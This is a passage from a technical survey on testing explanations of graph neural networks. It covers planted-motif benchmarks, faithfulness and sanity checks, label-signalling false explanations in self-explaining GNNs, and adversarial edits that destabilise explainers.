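| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.551 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.205 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.154 | 0.433 |
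| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.169 | 0.375 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

SubgraphX does best on the house graphs, both in overlap with the planted explanation and in faithfulness. On the benzene molecules, it finds the most of the ring but is no more faithful than random scores, while Integrated Gradients finds the least and is the most faithful. Across the eight explainers, the rank correlation between overlap and unfaithfulness on benzene is 0.81, so explainers that recover more of the ring tend to have worse faithfulness scores. The overlap scores could be misleading because the network may use only part of the ring, or the faithfulness scores could be misleading because the network may respond unpredictably when the test keeps only a quarter of the atoms.

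The same conflict appears on the house graphs when the explanations consist of edges. SubgraphX has the highest overlap (0.271) but is less faithful than random scores (0.548 against 0.419, where lower is better). PGExplainer overlaps less than random scores do but has the best faithfulness score (0.171).

Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that explainers fail on larger planted explanations. They based this on the unfaithfulness score rather than on overlap with the motif. The score averaged 0.7476 over the eight explainers for house motifs and was 59.98% lower for triangle motifs. But the triangle graphs also had classes of equal size and less informative node features, so motif size may not account for the whole difference. The 0.7476 average is also hard to reconcile with the paper's tables for house graphs, where the eight scores average 0.48 for a GIN and 0.58 for a GCN. The explainers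 all date from 2021 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### When the planted answer is wrong for the network

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a planted answer can be the wrong standard for an explainer. The motif determines the label, but the network may have learned to predict it in another way. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified. Faber and Wattenhofer, with Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, later found examples of two of these pitfalls in *DT+GNN* (2022). The DT+GNN network replaces its neural components with small decision trees after training, so its rules can be read directly.

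A network may rely on the absence of a motif. DT+GNN perfectly separates the houses and rings of BA-2motifs by checking whether at least five nodes belong to a house. If not, it predicts "ring" by default, without having learned to detect rings. An explainer that doesn't highlight the ring is therefore right about this network, but the benchmark counts the result as an error.

The motif may also contain more evidence than the network needs. In Tree-Cycles, six-node rings are attached to a binary tree, where no node except the root has exactly two neighbours. DT+GNN identifies a ring node by checking whether its neighbours have two neighbours each. This takes two rounds of message passing, which is too few for information to reach the node from the opposite side of the ring. For one such node, Müller and colleagues consider the correct explanation to be its neighbours' neighbours. These are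 two of the ring's six nodes, so the explanation's overlap with the planted answer is 0.33.

An explainer can also find the motif without examining the network. Personalised PageRank scores each node by how often a random walk visits it when the walk keeps restarting at the node to be explained. The walk mostly visits nearby nodes, and in many benchmarks these belong to the motif. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers for node classification, included this method as a baseline. PageRank did best on the artificial benchmarks, although gradient-based methods did better on tasks with a more complex graph structure. Random scores are therefore too weak a control, and the tester should also include a baseline that uses the graph but ignores the network.

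If the model is weak, a low overlap may also reflect the model's errors rather than the explainer's. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, a GIN classified only 81% of the molecules in Mutagenicity correctly. When the network gets a molecule wrong, the chemically correct reason for the true label cannot fully explain the network's answer.

Finally, the architecture may force the network to use irrelevant nodes. Suppose a node has three neighbours in the motif and 47 outside it, and the network averages their messages. The neighbours outside the motif then make up 94% of the average. An explainer that gives them substantial scores may be describing the computation correctly.

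Faber and his co-authors continued to use planted answers. They distrusted deletion tests more, because of redundant evidence and distribution shift, and designed three new artificial benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls. One is the infection task on which Shin and colleagues tested attention weights. Every node on the path from an infected node matters for the distance, so the planted answer contains little surplus evidence. Networks can also learn the task well. Müller and colleagues' GIN reached 98% accuracy, and DT+GNN reached 100%. Faber and his co-authors tested gradient-based explainers and two explainers designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. According to Chaszczewicz, the two graph explainers did poorly, the gradient-based ones had mixed results, and none did well on all three benchmarks.

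Later comparisons did not settle which explainer is best. Chaszczewicz describes one that favoured SubgraphX, another that favoured gradient-based methods, and a third in which the best explainer changed with the dataset and the GNN's architecture. This is expected if networks with different architectures learn different rules from the same data.

### Molecules with known answers

Molecules are realistic graphs that can be labelled by a simple rule. GraphXAI includes 8,671 molecules labelled by whether they contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon–oxygen double bond). On these molecules, SubgraphX had an overlap of 0.008 with the planted answer, compared with 0.087 for random scores. This may be because SubgraphX searches for a connected subgraph, while the fluorine and the carbonyl can be in different parts of a molecule.

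The right explanation is less certain when the labels come from an experiment. For their version of MUTAG, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 1,768 of 4,337 molecules whose labels matched the presence or absence of certain toxic groups. This makes the groups perfect predictors in the remaining data, so a network is more likely to use them, but it also removes the cases that contradict the planted explanation. The eight explainers' overlap with the planted explanation ranged from 0.022 to 0.085, compared with 0.044 for random scores.

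The scoring partly explains these low figures. The molecules have 29 atoms on average, so the top 25% is about seven atoms, but a nitro group has only three. Even an explainer that ranked those three atoms first would get an overlap of about 3/7, or 0.43.

All 188 molecules in the original MUTAG dataset have a nitro group. Müller and colleagues found that a simple rule based on counting the atoms' neighbours reached 89% accuracy on them, while their GIN reached 88%. High accuracy on MUTAG is therefore no evidence that a network has learned any particular chemical group.

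*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) introduces a benchmark of real molecules to address the shortage of realistic tests. It covers a range of tasks, each with a known rationale for the labels. The paper also found limitations in existing explainers. Such benchmarks avoid unrealistic graphs, but they cannot guarantee that the network has learned the known rationale.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

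The score in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which uses explanations to guide the training of new networks, needs no planted answer. The guidance is a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation. The score compares accuracy on unfamiliar graphs with and without it:

EGS = 100 × (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

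If guidance raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, the explanation-generalisation score (EGS) is 5. The experiments used two artificial datasets, with triangles and pentagons as motifs, and two datasets of molecules. Each dataset was split into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, and the networks trained on one part and were tested on the other three. Covering all the datasets, properties, explainers and architectures required training 11,200 models.

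For a graph attention network guided by the known correct explanations, the main table reports positive scores in all 32 settings, from 0.01 to 10.58. Each score is the highest of three results, which weakens this evidence. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight, or in about 28 of the 32 settings. With a GIN, guidance lowered accuracy in two of the four parts of the fluorine–carbonyl data.

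The results for actual explainers also depend on how the method processes their output. The method reduces each explainer's output to one typical subgraph and marks every occurrence of that subgraph as important. On the triangle dataset, the subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node was then marked as important, which left nothing to penalise, so many explainers scored exactly zero. On the molecules with mutagenicity labels, most explainers scored above zero, but lower than the correct explanations.

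The score measures how useful an explanation is for training, so a faithful explanation of a flawed network can score poorly. McCloskey and colleagues' network relied mainly on NH2+, which is only part of the binding rule. A new network trained to focus on that group would probably generalise less well than one trained to focus on the whole rule.

### Checking that the network uses the motif

Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, planted a misleading cue as well as a motif. In their MixMotif dataset, each graph joins a motif to a base graph, and a setting controls how strongly the type of base is tied to the type of motif. The two are unrelated at zero, but at higher values a network can use the base as a shortcut. PGExplainer highlighted mostly the motif for a network trained on clean data and gave similar explanations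 for a network trained on biased data. Both sets of explanations would score highly on an ordinary benchmark, but those for the network trained on biased data were unfaithful if that network did rely on the base.

Recovering the motif is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the tester has shown separately that the network uses the motif. High accuracy is not enough, because some networks achieve it by recognising houses and treating everything else as a ring. If the network uses the motif, its prediction should change when the tester replaces the motif with a similar structure and keeps the rest of the graph fixed. The prediction should stay the same when the tester keeps the motif and replaces parts of the rest. Reading the rules of a network like DT+GNN gives more direct evidence, but only about that network, since a GIN trained on the same graphs may have learned different rules.

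In the triangle and pentagon datasets from the work on generalisation, the negative examples have one edge deleted from every motif. This keeps the two classes similar but leaves the negative graphs with fewer edges, so a network could tell the classes apart by the number of edges instead of the shape. Moving an edge instead of deleting it would keep that number the same.

### A planted test for pattern weights

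Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to testing λ because their motifs belong to several pattern families. A house motif contains a triangle and a square, so it can affect the branches for cycles, cliques and graphlets. A test of λ needs graphs in which only one family is informative about the label.

A benchmark could use graphs that each consist of a ring of ten nodes and a chain of ten nodes, with an edge joining the first node of the ring to the first node of the chain. Two neighbouring nodes are red, and the rest have random colours other than red. The red nodes are the fifth and sixth in the ring for class A, and the fifth and sixth in the chain for class B.

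Every connected piece of up to five nodes is then equally common in the two classes, and so, on average, is each colouring of it. A piece that contains a red node is too small to show whether it comes from the ring or the chain. If the sampler limits paths, trees, stars and graphlets to five nodes, only the cycle branch can tell the classes apart, because it receives the whole ring. The largest cliques are single edges. There are no wheels, so the tester can remove the wheel branch.

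The test has four steps:

1. Train a separate network on each family alone. Cycles should give nearly perfect accuracy and every other family about 50%. If another family does better, the design has leaked information.
2. Train the full network from several random seeds and record λ.
3. Replace each branch's output with its mean. Accuracy should fall to about 50% for cycles and stay the same for the others, which confirms that the network uses the ring.
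4. Repeat the experiment with a label that the ring cannot reveal. For example, put both red nodes in the chain every time, and let the label depend on whether they are neighbours or have one node between them.

The fourth step is needed because PXGL-GNN gave the same pattern the largest weight with and without labels on all eight real datasets. A method that always gave cycles the largest weight would pass the test on the first task. If λ reflects influence, the weight on cycles should be the largest in the first task and close to zero in the second.

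λ might fail even this simple test. With six branches, a network could keep every weight at 0.167 and still classify the graphs perfectly, as long as its classifier ignored the five uninformative representations. λ would then fail to identify the only family the network can use. Passing would support reading the weights as importance for networks trained in the same way on tasks where one family carries all the information. Molecules are a harder case because the same atoms and bonds enter through several branches, and the evidence for a label may be divided among those branches.

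## Tests on explanations known to be false

Besides using planted answers to check whether an explainer finds the right explanation, testers need a negative control, which checks whether a faithfulness test rejects an explanation known to be false. If the test accepts explanations that have nothing to do with the model, a good score on it is weak evidence that any explanation is faithful.

### Scrambling the model's weights

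Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a control of this kind for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and ran the explanation method again. Their simplest illustration is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which a gradient method explains with the pair (w₁, w₂). If the trained weights are (3, 1) and the random ones are (−0.5, 2), the explanation changes with the model, as it should. An explanation that stays the same cannot describe what the model learned, because the randomized model no longer contains it. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same explanations before and after randomization.

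*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) applies the idea to a two-layer GNN that classifies nodes. The paper's explainer runs the network on every connected subgraph of up to four nodes around the target node and picks one that balances two criteria. Randomising the network's last layer changed the chosen subgraph only a little when the predicted class stayed the same, and more when the class changed. The explainer therefore passes, but the paper describes the check as necessary but not sufficient.

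*GNN-VIEW* (2026) runs a more careful version of the test on a GNN that forecasts the weather. It scrambles all the weights, using five random seeds, and explains each forecast with Integrated Gradients and with a faster method that multiplies each input by its gradient. Two explanations of the same forecast might look alike just because the networks share an input and an architecture, so the paper also compares the scrambled networks' explanations with one another. These resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's explanations. This held for 50 random forecasts and for 50 with the largest errors, so both methods passed. However, the ranking of weather variables partly followed the size of the inputs, and the paper needed a separate deletion test to confirm that the top variables were the ones that changed the forecast.

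The result is harder to interpret when the explainer is itself a trained network, like PGExplainer. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.272 ± 0.061 between an explainer's scores before and after scrambling the detector it explains. The paper explains that some correlation is expected because the explainer keeps its own trained weights, whereas a method like GNNExplainer fits a new mask to the scrambled network. It therefore recommends comparing explainers only with others of the same type. The correlation is still a problem, though, because that part of the ranking comes from the explainer and not from the detector. Retraining the explainer on the scrambled detector would make the comparison with GNNExplainer fairer.

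An explainer that returned new random scores each time would easily pass the check, so passing it proves little. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats lower similarity after a change to the model as better, so random scores would do very well by that rule. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes the same point about noisy explanations.

Failing the check can also be misleading. The same paper found that scrambling a network from the output downwards barely changes some statistics of its activations, so a clean explanation can justifiably stay similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats this caution. The result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

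### Random subgraphs

Another control keeps the model and replaces the explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) applies this control to the self-explaining designs GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN on four datasets, including the 188 molecules of MUTAG. GISST selects edges and features with an attention layer, while ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the input with learned prototypes.

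On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both had an unfaithfulness score of 0.00, the best possible. On BA-2motifs, one version of PIGNN classified every graph correctly, but deleting the subgraphs it gave as explanations changed about 1% of its predictions, while deleting random subgraphs changed 50%. Random subgraphs did at least as well as the network's own explanations in 15 of the 42 comparisons in the paper's main table.

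DeepLift, which ignores graph structure, was one of the post-hoc explainers that did worse than random edge scores in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*.

A random subgraph can include part of the real evidence by chance, especially if the graph contains that evidence several times. A stricter control therefore needs explanations that cannot be right.

### Explanations that signal the answer

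Azzolin and colleagues found such explanations in self-explaining GNNs, where an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from it. Their 2026 paper, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, illustrates the problem with an artificial dataset, RBGV. Each graph contains up to 100 red and up to 100 blue nodes, connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes occur in every graph, so their presence gives no information about the label.

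A network can nevertheless classify every graph correctly while presenting one of these two nodes as its explanation:

- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers 1 if it receives the violet node, 0 if it receives the green node, and 0.5 if it receives anything else.

For a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the network answers 0 and gives the green node as the reason. The extractor has already solved the task and uses the green node only to pass on the answer. A user would conclude that green nodes matter and red and blue ones do not, when the reverse is true. Swapping the roles of the two colours would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

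Azzolin and colleagues prove that the training objectives of several published designs allow this. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The true label is a fixed function of the graph.
- The data have an anchor set, which consists of one node for each class, with all of these nodes present in every graph.
- The extractor is hard, meaning that it gives each node either the top score of 1 or a fixed score that marks it as irrelevant, and it always selects at least one node.

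Under these conditions, the expected loss is as low as possible when the extractor encodes the label with an anchor node and the classifier decodes it. The theorem covers GSAT, GMT-lin, LRI (a relative of GSAT for points in space), CAL (which is meant to separate causal features from incidental ones) and SMGNN (the group's earlier design, which rewards small explanations).

The proof for GSAT shows why. Besides the classification error, GSAT's loss includes a penalty for each node with score p,

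p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

where r is the score of an irrelevant node. The penalty is 0 for a node with score r and ln(1/r) for a node with score 1. With r = 0.3, the value used for RBGV, showing the green node costs 1.20, before multiplication by a constant. An honest explanation that showed 50 red nodes would cost 60.2. The signal allows perfect classification, and no hard extractor can select fewer than one node, so no solution has a lower loss.

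Therefore, for every design in the theorem except CAL, every lowest-loss solution shows exactly one node. No single node determines which colour is in the majority, so on RBGV every such solution hides most of what the network uses. The theorem does not prove that training will find one of these solutions, and real extractors can give intermediate scores.

Few real datasets have a node for each class that appears in every graph, but a second theorem relaxes this condition. Each class can instead have its own group of small subgraphs, as long as no subgraph belongs to two groups and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its class's group. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true explanation, using them to signal the class gives a loss at least as low as showing the true explanation.

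### Which tests reject them

Someone who controls the training can make a self-explaining GNN show a chosen explanation at similar accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks as negative controls. Besides RBGV, they used three datasets in which the false explanations consisted of the following parts:

- MNISTsp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of small patches. The explanations were patches of background.
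- Mutagenicity is the collection of 4,337 molecules, which the paper calls MUTAG. The explanations were the carbon atoms for one class and the hydrogen atoms for the other.
- SST2P turns sentences from film reviews into graphs of words, with an unconnected comma and full stop added to each. The explanations were these punctuation marks.

Each test that samples could try up to 50 altered versions of each graph. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any allowed change to the complement changed the prediction or left it uncertain, with a probability of about 0.4 to 0.6. A necessity test rejected the explanation if an allowed change to it left the prediction the same. The table gives the percentage of false explanations that each test rejected, so higher is better. Suf swaps the complement with that of another graph in the same class, CF randomises the extractor's scores, and EST is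 the paper's own test.

| Dataset and network | Fid− | RFid− | Suf | Fid+ | CF | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, SMGNN | 12 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| RBGV, GSAT | 12 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 50 | 49 |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 65 | 99 | 99 | 38 | 95 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 59 | 72 | 99 | 5 | 55 | 96 |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 21 | 70 | 99 | 5 | 68 | 94 |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 8 | 4 | 14 | 44 | 23 | 54 |
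| SST2P, GSAT | 51 | 14 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 62 |

The graph with three red nodes and two blue ones shows how the green node passes these tests. Fid− deletes everything except the green node and runs the whole network again, including the extractor. The extractor now counts zero red and zero blue nodes, a tie, so it selects the green node and the answer is still 0. RFid− deletes only edges, which doesn't change the counts. Suf adds nodes from another graph labeled 0, which has at least as many red nodes as blue, so the answer stays 0.

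Necessity tests fail for a different reason. Deleting the green node removes the classifier's signal, so its output is 0.5. The green node therefore counts as necessary, and requiring an explanation to be both necessary and sufficient would not exclude it. On Mutagenicity, Fid+ deletes all the carbon or all the hydrogen atoms. Removing so many atoms is likely to change the prediction whatever the network relies on, which may be why Fid+ rejected only 5% of the false explanations.

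### The extension sufficiency test

EST, the extension sufficiency test, considers every graph between the explanation R and the input graph G:

EST(R, G) = maximum of d(output for G, output for G′) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d measures the difference between two outputs. A value near zero means that no combination of node and edge deletions outside the explanation matters much. In the example, deleting two of the three red nodes leaves one red and two blue. The extractor switches to the violet node, the answer becomes 1, and EST rejects the green node. EST takes the maximum because an average could hide a rare deletion with a large effect.

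There are too many such graphs to check them all, so the practical version samples 50. For each sample, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability 1/2, and then each remaining edge outside the explanation with probability 1/2. This search can easily miss a counterexample. If a graph has 60 red and 30 blue nodes, only about one sample in 2,000 has more blue nodes than red. The chance of finding such a sample is about 2.5% with 50 samples and 40% with 1,000. This is probably why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations on RBGV. For GSAT on this dataset, the rejection rate rose to about 65% with larger budgets, while the other tests either did not improve or levelled off at about 17%.

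EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because a partial graph may change the output simply because it is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider trusting a false explanation worse. They measured it with a positive control, in which networks gave explanations that contained everything relevant to the task. On RBGV, the explanations were all the red nodes for label 0 and all the blue nodes for label 1. On MNISTsp, they were the digit and the patches next to it. EST wrongly rejected 1% of them on RBGV and 1 to 7% on MNISTsp.

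Suf rejected 76 to 93% of the same explanations on RBGV and 35 to 86% on MNISTsp, so its 99% in several rows of the earlier table is less impressive than it looks. Its rejections on RBGV are not simply errors, because whether an explanation is sufficient there depends on whether the tester allows additions. If the explanation is three red nodes, no deletion elsewhere can put blue in the majority, but a swap can bring in 40 blue nodes from a larger graph.

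There was no positive control for molecules, where shift is a particular concern. A bond between two atoms outside the explanation survives with probability 1/8, because the sample must keep both atoms and then the bond, so most samples are collections of fragments. Rejecting 94% of the false explanations for GSAT was correct, but the test might also reject many good explanations of molecules.

Like Fid−, EST cannot detect redundant parts of an explanation. If an explanation already contains everything the network uses, adding irrelevant nodes only reduces the number of deletions to try.

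Azzolin and colleagues also added coloured patches that revealed the digit to the MNISTsp graphs and trained networks to show only the digit as their explanation. These explanations matched the expected answer almost perfectly, but giving the patches another digit's colour cut accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's and 54% of GSAT's, not much better than Fid−, which rejected 51% and 45%.

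### False explanations without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks with their usual objectives, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations. The table shows accuracy and the percentage of explanations that each test rejected. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes (10% for SST2P).

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | EST | Fid− | RFid− | Typical explanation |
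|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 | green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | background |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | scattered atoms |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 | scattered atoms |
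| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | words that express emotion |
| SST2P, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | punctuation and words such as "by" |

SMGNN on MNISTsp is the clearest failure. It usually recognises the digit, but its explanation marks the background. On RBGV, GSAT's explanation is a single node, as the loss would suggest. The node's colour is relevant, but the explanation does not show that the network compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. In one run, EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, Fid− rejected 0.9% and RFid− rejected none.

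GSAT's results on MNISTsp and SST2P look similar but have different causes. On MNISTsp, the explanations mostly contain the digit, and EST rejects few of them. On SST2P, the scores are all close to 1, so the explanation is the whole sentence. It passes every sufficiency test but does not identify which words matter.

The results for molecules are the least certain. The explanations often consist of single atoms that are common in both classes, and the three tests largely agree in rejecting them. But nobody knows the right answer for these networks. Some predictions were also close to the undecided range, with probabilities such as 0.626 and 0.653, so a small effect from damaging the molecule would be enough to cause a rejection.

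### Negative controls for pattern weights

The theorem does not apply to λ because the signalling trick requires an extractor that can make a different choice for each graph. PXGL-GNN uses the same seven weights for every molecule, so the weights cannot encode an individual molecule's label. Its classifier also receives the output of all seven branches, even those with low weights.

The problem would return if a network computed new pattern weights for each graph. Suppose one branch always outputs (1, 0) and another always outputs (0, 1). If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for graphs of class A and the reverse for class B, the weighted sum is (0.9, 0.1) for class A and (0.1, 0.9) for class B. The classifier can read the class from this sum, although neither branch's output depends on the graph.

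Parameter randomisation is not a very useful test of λ. If the tester scrambles the seven GNNs but leaves λ alone, λ fails automatically, because the weight on cycles is still 0.654 even though the cycle branch now produces meaningless output. Scrambling λ as well changes it by definition, so it passes automatically. Shuffling the labels and training a new network would be more informative, although cycles might well keep the largest weight on MUTAG, as they did without labels.

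The rescaled copy of the MUTAG network is a better negative control. It swaps the weights on cycles and paths but makes the same predictions as the original, so at most one of the two rankings can be right, and a valid test must reject at least one. Accuracy fails this control because it is the same for both networks. Switching off branches passes because it gives the same influences in both networks, and these cannot match two different rankings.

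EST can also be adapted to patterns. To test whether cycles are sufficient, the tester keeps the cycle branch's output, replaces the outputs of each possible subset of the other branches in turn with their means, and checks whether the prediction ever changes. The six other branches have only 64 subsets, so the tester can try them all without a search budget. For the 188 molecules in MUTAG, this takes 12,032 passes through the small classifier.

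In the earlier example, the weights are 0.6 on cycles, 0.3 on paths and 0.1 on stars, and the network predicts A if the total is above 0.75. The table gives the total and the prediction when only the listed branches keep their own values.

| Branches kept | A graph | B graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 0.75 (B) | 0.75 (B) |
| Cycles and paths | 0.60 (B) | 0.90 (A) |
| Cycles and stars | 1.65 (A) | −0.15 (B) |
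| Stars | 1.65 (A) | −0.15 (B) |
| Stars and paths | 1.50 (A) | 0.00 (B) |
| All three | 1.50 (A) | 0.00 (B) |

Cycles have the largest weight but fail the test for both graphs, because some combinations that include them give the wrong class. Stars have the smallest weight and pass for both, because every combination that includes them preserves the prediction. As with EST, the full set of branches always passes, so the tester should look for the smallest set that passes.

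## Unstable weights and leaked information in ordinarily trained models

Explanations can also be unreliable even when nobody has tried to make them false. A small edit to the graph or a second run can change an explanation, and a network can use parts of the graph that its own explanation leaves out.

### Edits that keep the prediction but change the explanation

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) presents two attacks on explainers that perturb the input graph. Both search for a few edge changes that alter the explanation while preserving a correct prediction. Changing only two edges could change 70% of the explanatory edges. The same kind of edit also changed half of the explanatory edges from an explainer that fits a simpler surrogate model to the network. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) optimised its edits against PGExplainer, but they also disrupted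 GradCAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

These are worst cases, because an attack picks the most damaging edits it can find. A changed explanation may also be correct. For example, the earlier network predicts "mutagenic" for either a nitro group or an amine group, and an explainer might mark the nitro group in a molecule that has both. If an edit destroys the nitro group, the prediction stays the same, but a faithful explanation has to switch to the amine group. To check whether a changed explanation reflects a change in the network's evidence, the tester can remove the original explanation subgraph from both the original and the edited graph. If the predictions respond in the same way, the network probably still relies on the same evidence, and the change came from the explainer.

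*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) introduces a defence called XGNNCert. It divides a graph into subgraphs that share no nodes, so a few edits to the graph can affect only a few subgraphs, and then combines the subgraphs' predictions and explanations by voting. Up to a set number of edits, the vote is guaranteed to give the correct prediction and a similar explanation. The guarantee does not cover the classification of single nodes, because the node being classified would have to be in every subgraph. It also does not ensure that the explanation is right, only that it is stable.

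### Redundant edges and a second pass

Self-explaining GNNs also have instabilities. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2025), Tai and colleagues found that these models' explanations often contain redundant edges irrelevant to the task. They traced this to size penalties that are too weak, because graphs differ and researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy, which doesn't ensure a small explanation. To address this, they trained several networks and treated edges on which the networks differed as unreliable.

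The later paper compares two sets of edge scores from a single network. The extractor scores each edge. The tester then multiplies every edge by its score and runs the same network on the result to get a second set of scores. If the two sets differ, the explanation is self-inconsistent.

The direct cause is message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the lists of numbers at its two end nodes, and these lists already include information from the nodes' neighbours. On the second pass, the neighbours' messages are weaker, so the lists change and the scores can change too.

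This does not explain why the planted motif's edges mostly keep their scores on BA-2motifs while some other edges do not. The paper's hypothesis is that the network learns a signal that marks some edges as important or unimportant regardless of their surroundings, and that the remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on what surrounds them.

In support, the paper reports that an edge's score tends to change more when its neighbours' scores change more, especially for edges outside the motif. This is weak evidence, because neighbouring edges share a node, and a change to that node's list can affect both scores directly. The paper also varied the size penalty. Under the strongest penalty, the motif's edges became at least as sensitive to their surroundings as the others, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%. That fits the idea that the network could no longer keep a signal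 for every important edge. The paper acknowledges that it infers the groups of edges from their behaviour and has not proved the cause.

Its remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changes between passes:

corrected score = max(0, (1 − η · change) · first score),

where η sets the strength of the correction. The table applies it with η = 1 to the earlier triangle with a two-edge tail, using invented scores for the second pass.

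| Edge | In the motif | First pass | Second pass | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| b–c | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| c–d | no | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| a–c | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| d–e | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The correction moves c–d below a–c, which raises the AUC from 0.83 to 1. With η = 0.5, c–d would get 0.48 and stay above a–c.

Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four self-explaining designs, each built on GINs, and four datasets. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%, for a graph attention network on molecules with benzene rings. On BA-2motifs, where the AUC was already close to 99%, no gain exceeded 0.2 percentage points. The method adds 4 to 6% to the computing time, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five networks. Combining the method with the ensemble gave better results than the ensemble alone.

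These gains are in how well the explanations match known motifs. The faithfulness results are mixed. When CAL was built on GraphSAGE, another type of GNN, keeping only the explanation changed 6.2% of predictions on the benzene data before the correction and 14.8% after it. The paper attributes such results to distribution shift and notes that CAL uses the full graph for its final prediction anyway.

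A more basic problem with using corrected scores to explain the original prediction is that the classifier did not use them. In the example, the message along c–d reached the classifier at 0.6 of its strength, even if the reported score is later lowered to 0.36. One variant of the method removes this mismatch by feeding the corrected scores to the classifier and fine-tuning it on them for ten epochs, but the explanation then describes a slightly different network.

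### Stable explanations can be false

An extractor that gives every edge a score of 1 is perfectly self-consistent, because the second pass receives the same graph as the first. Training can push a network towards this solution. The table shows results for a graph attention network trained on Mutagenicity with an added penalty for self-inconsistency. All figures are percentages, and Fid− is the share of predictions that change when only the explanation is kept.

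| Training | Average edge score | AUC | Fid− | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 91.7 | 0.37 | 93.0 |
| With self-consistency penalty | 99.99 | 81.8 | 0.00 | 93.7 |
| With self-consistency and size penalties | 9.6 | 98.3 | 0.61 | 91.2 |

The self-consistency penalty alone produced a perfect Fid− and an explanation that covered almost the whole molecule. Adding a size penalty gave much smaller explanations that agreed better with chemistry, but accuracy fell by about two points.

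A small explanation can also be stable but false. In the earlier example of label signalling, the green node is a false explanation, yet the extractor selects it again on a second pass.

Pattern weights automatically pass both kinds of stability test. The weight of 0.654 on cycles is a fixed parameter after training, so editing a molecule or running the model again cannot change it. Only retraining can change it, and even if the weights are similar in every training run, they may reflect the training set-up rather than the patterns' influence on the model's predictions.

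### Early measurements of self-explaining networks

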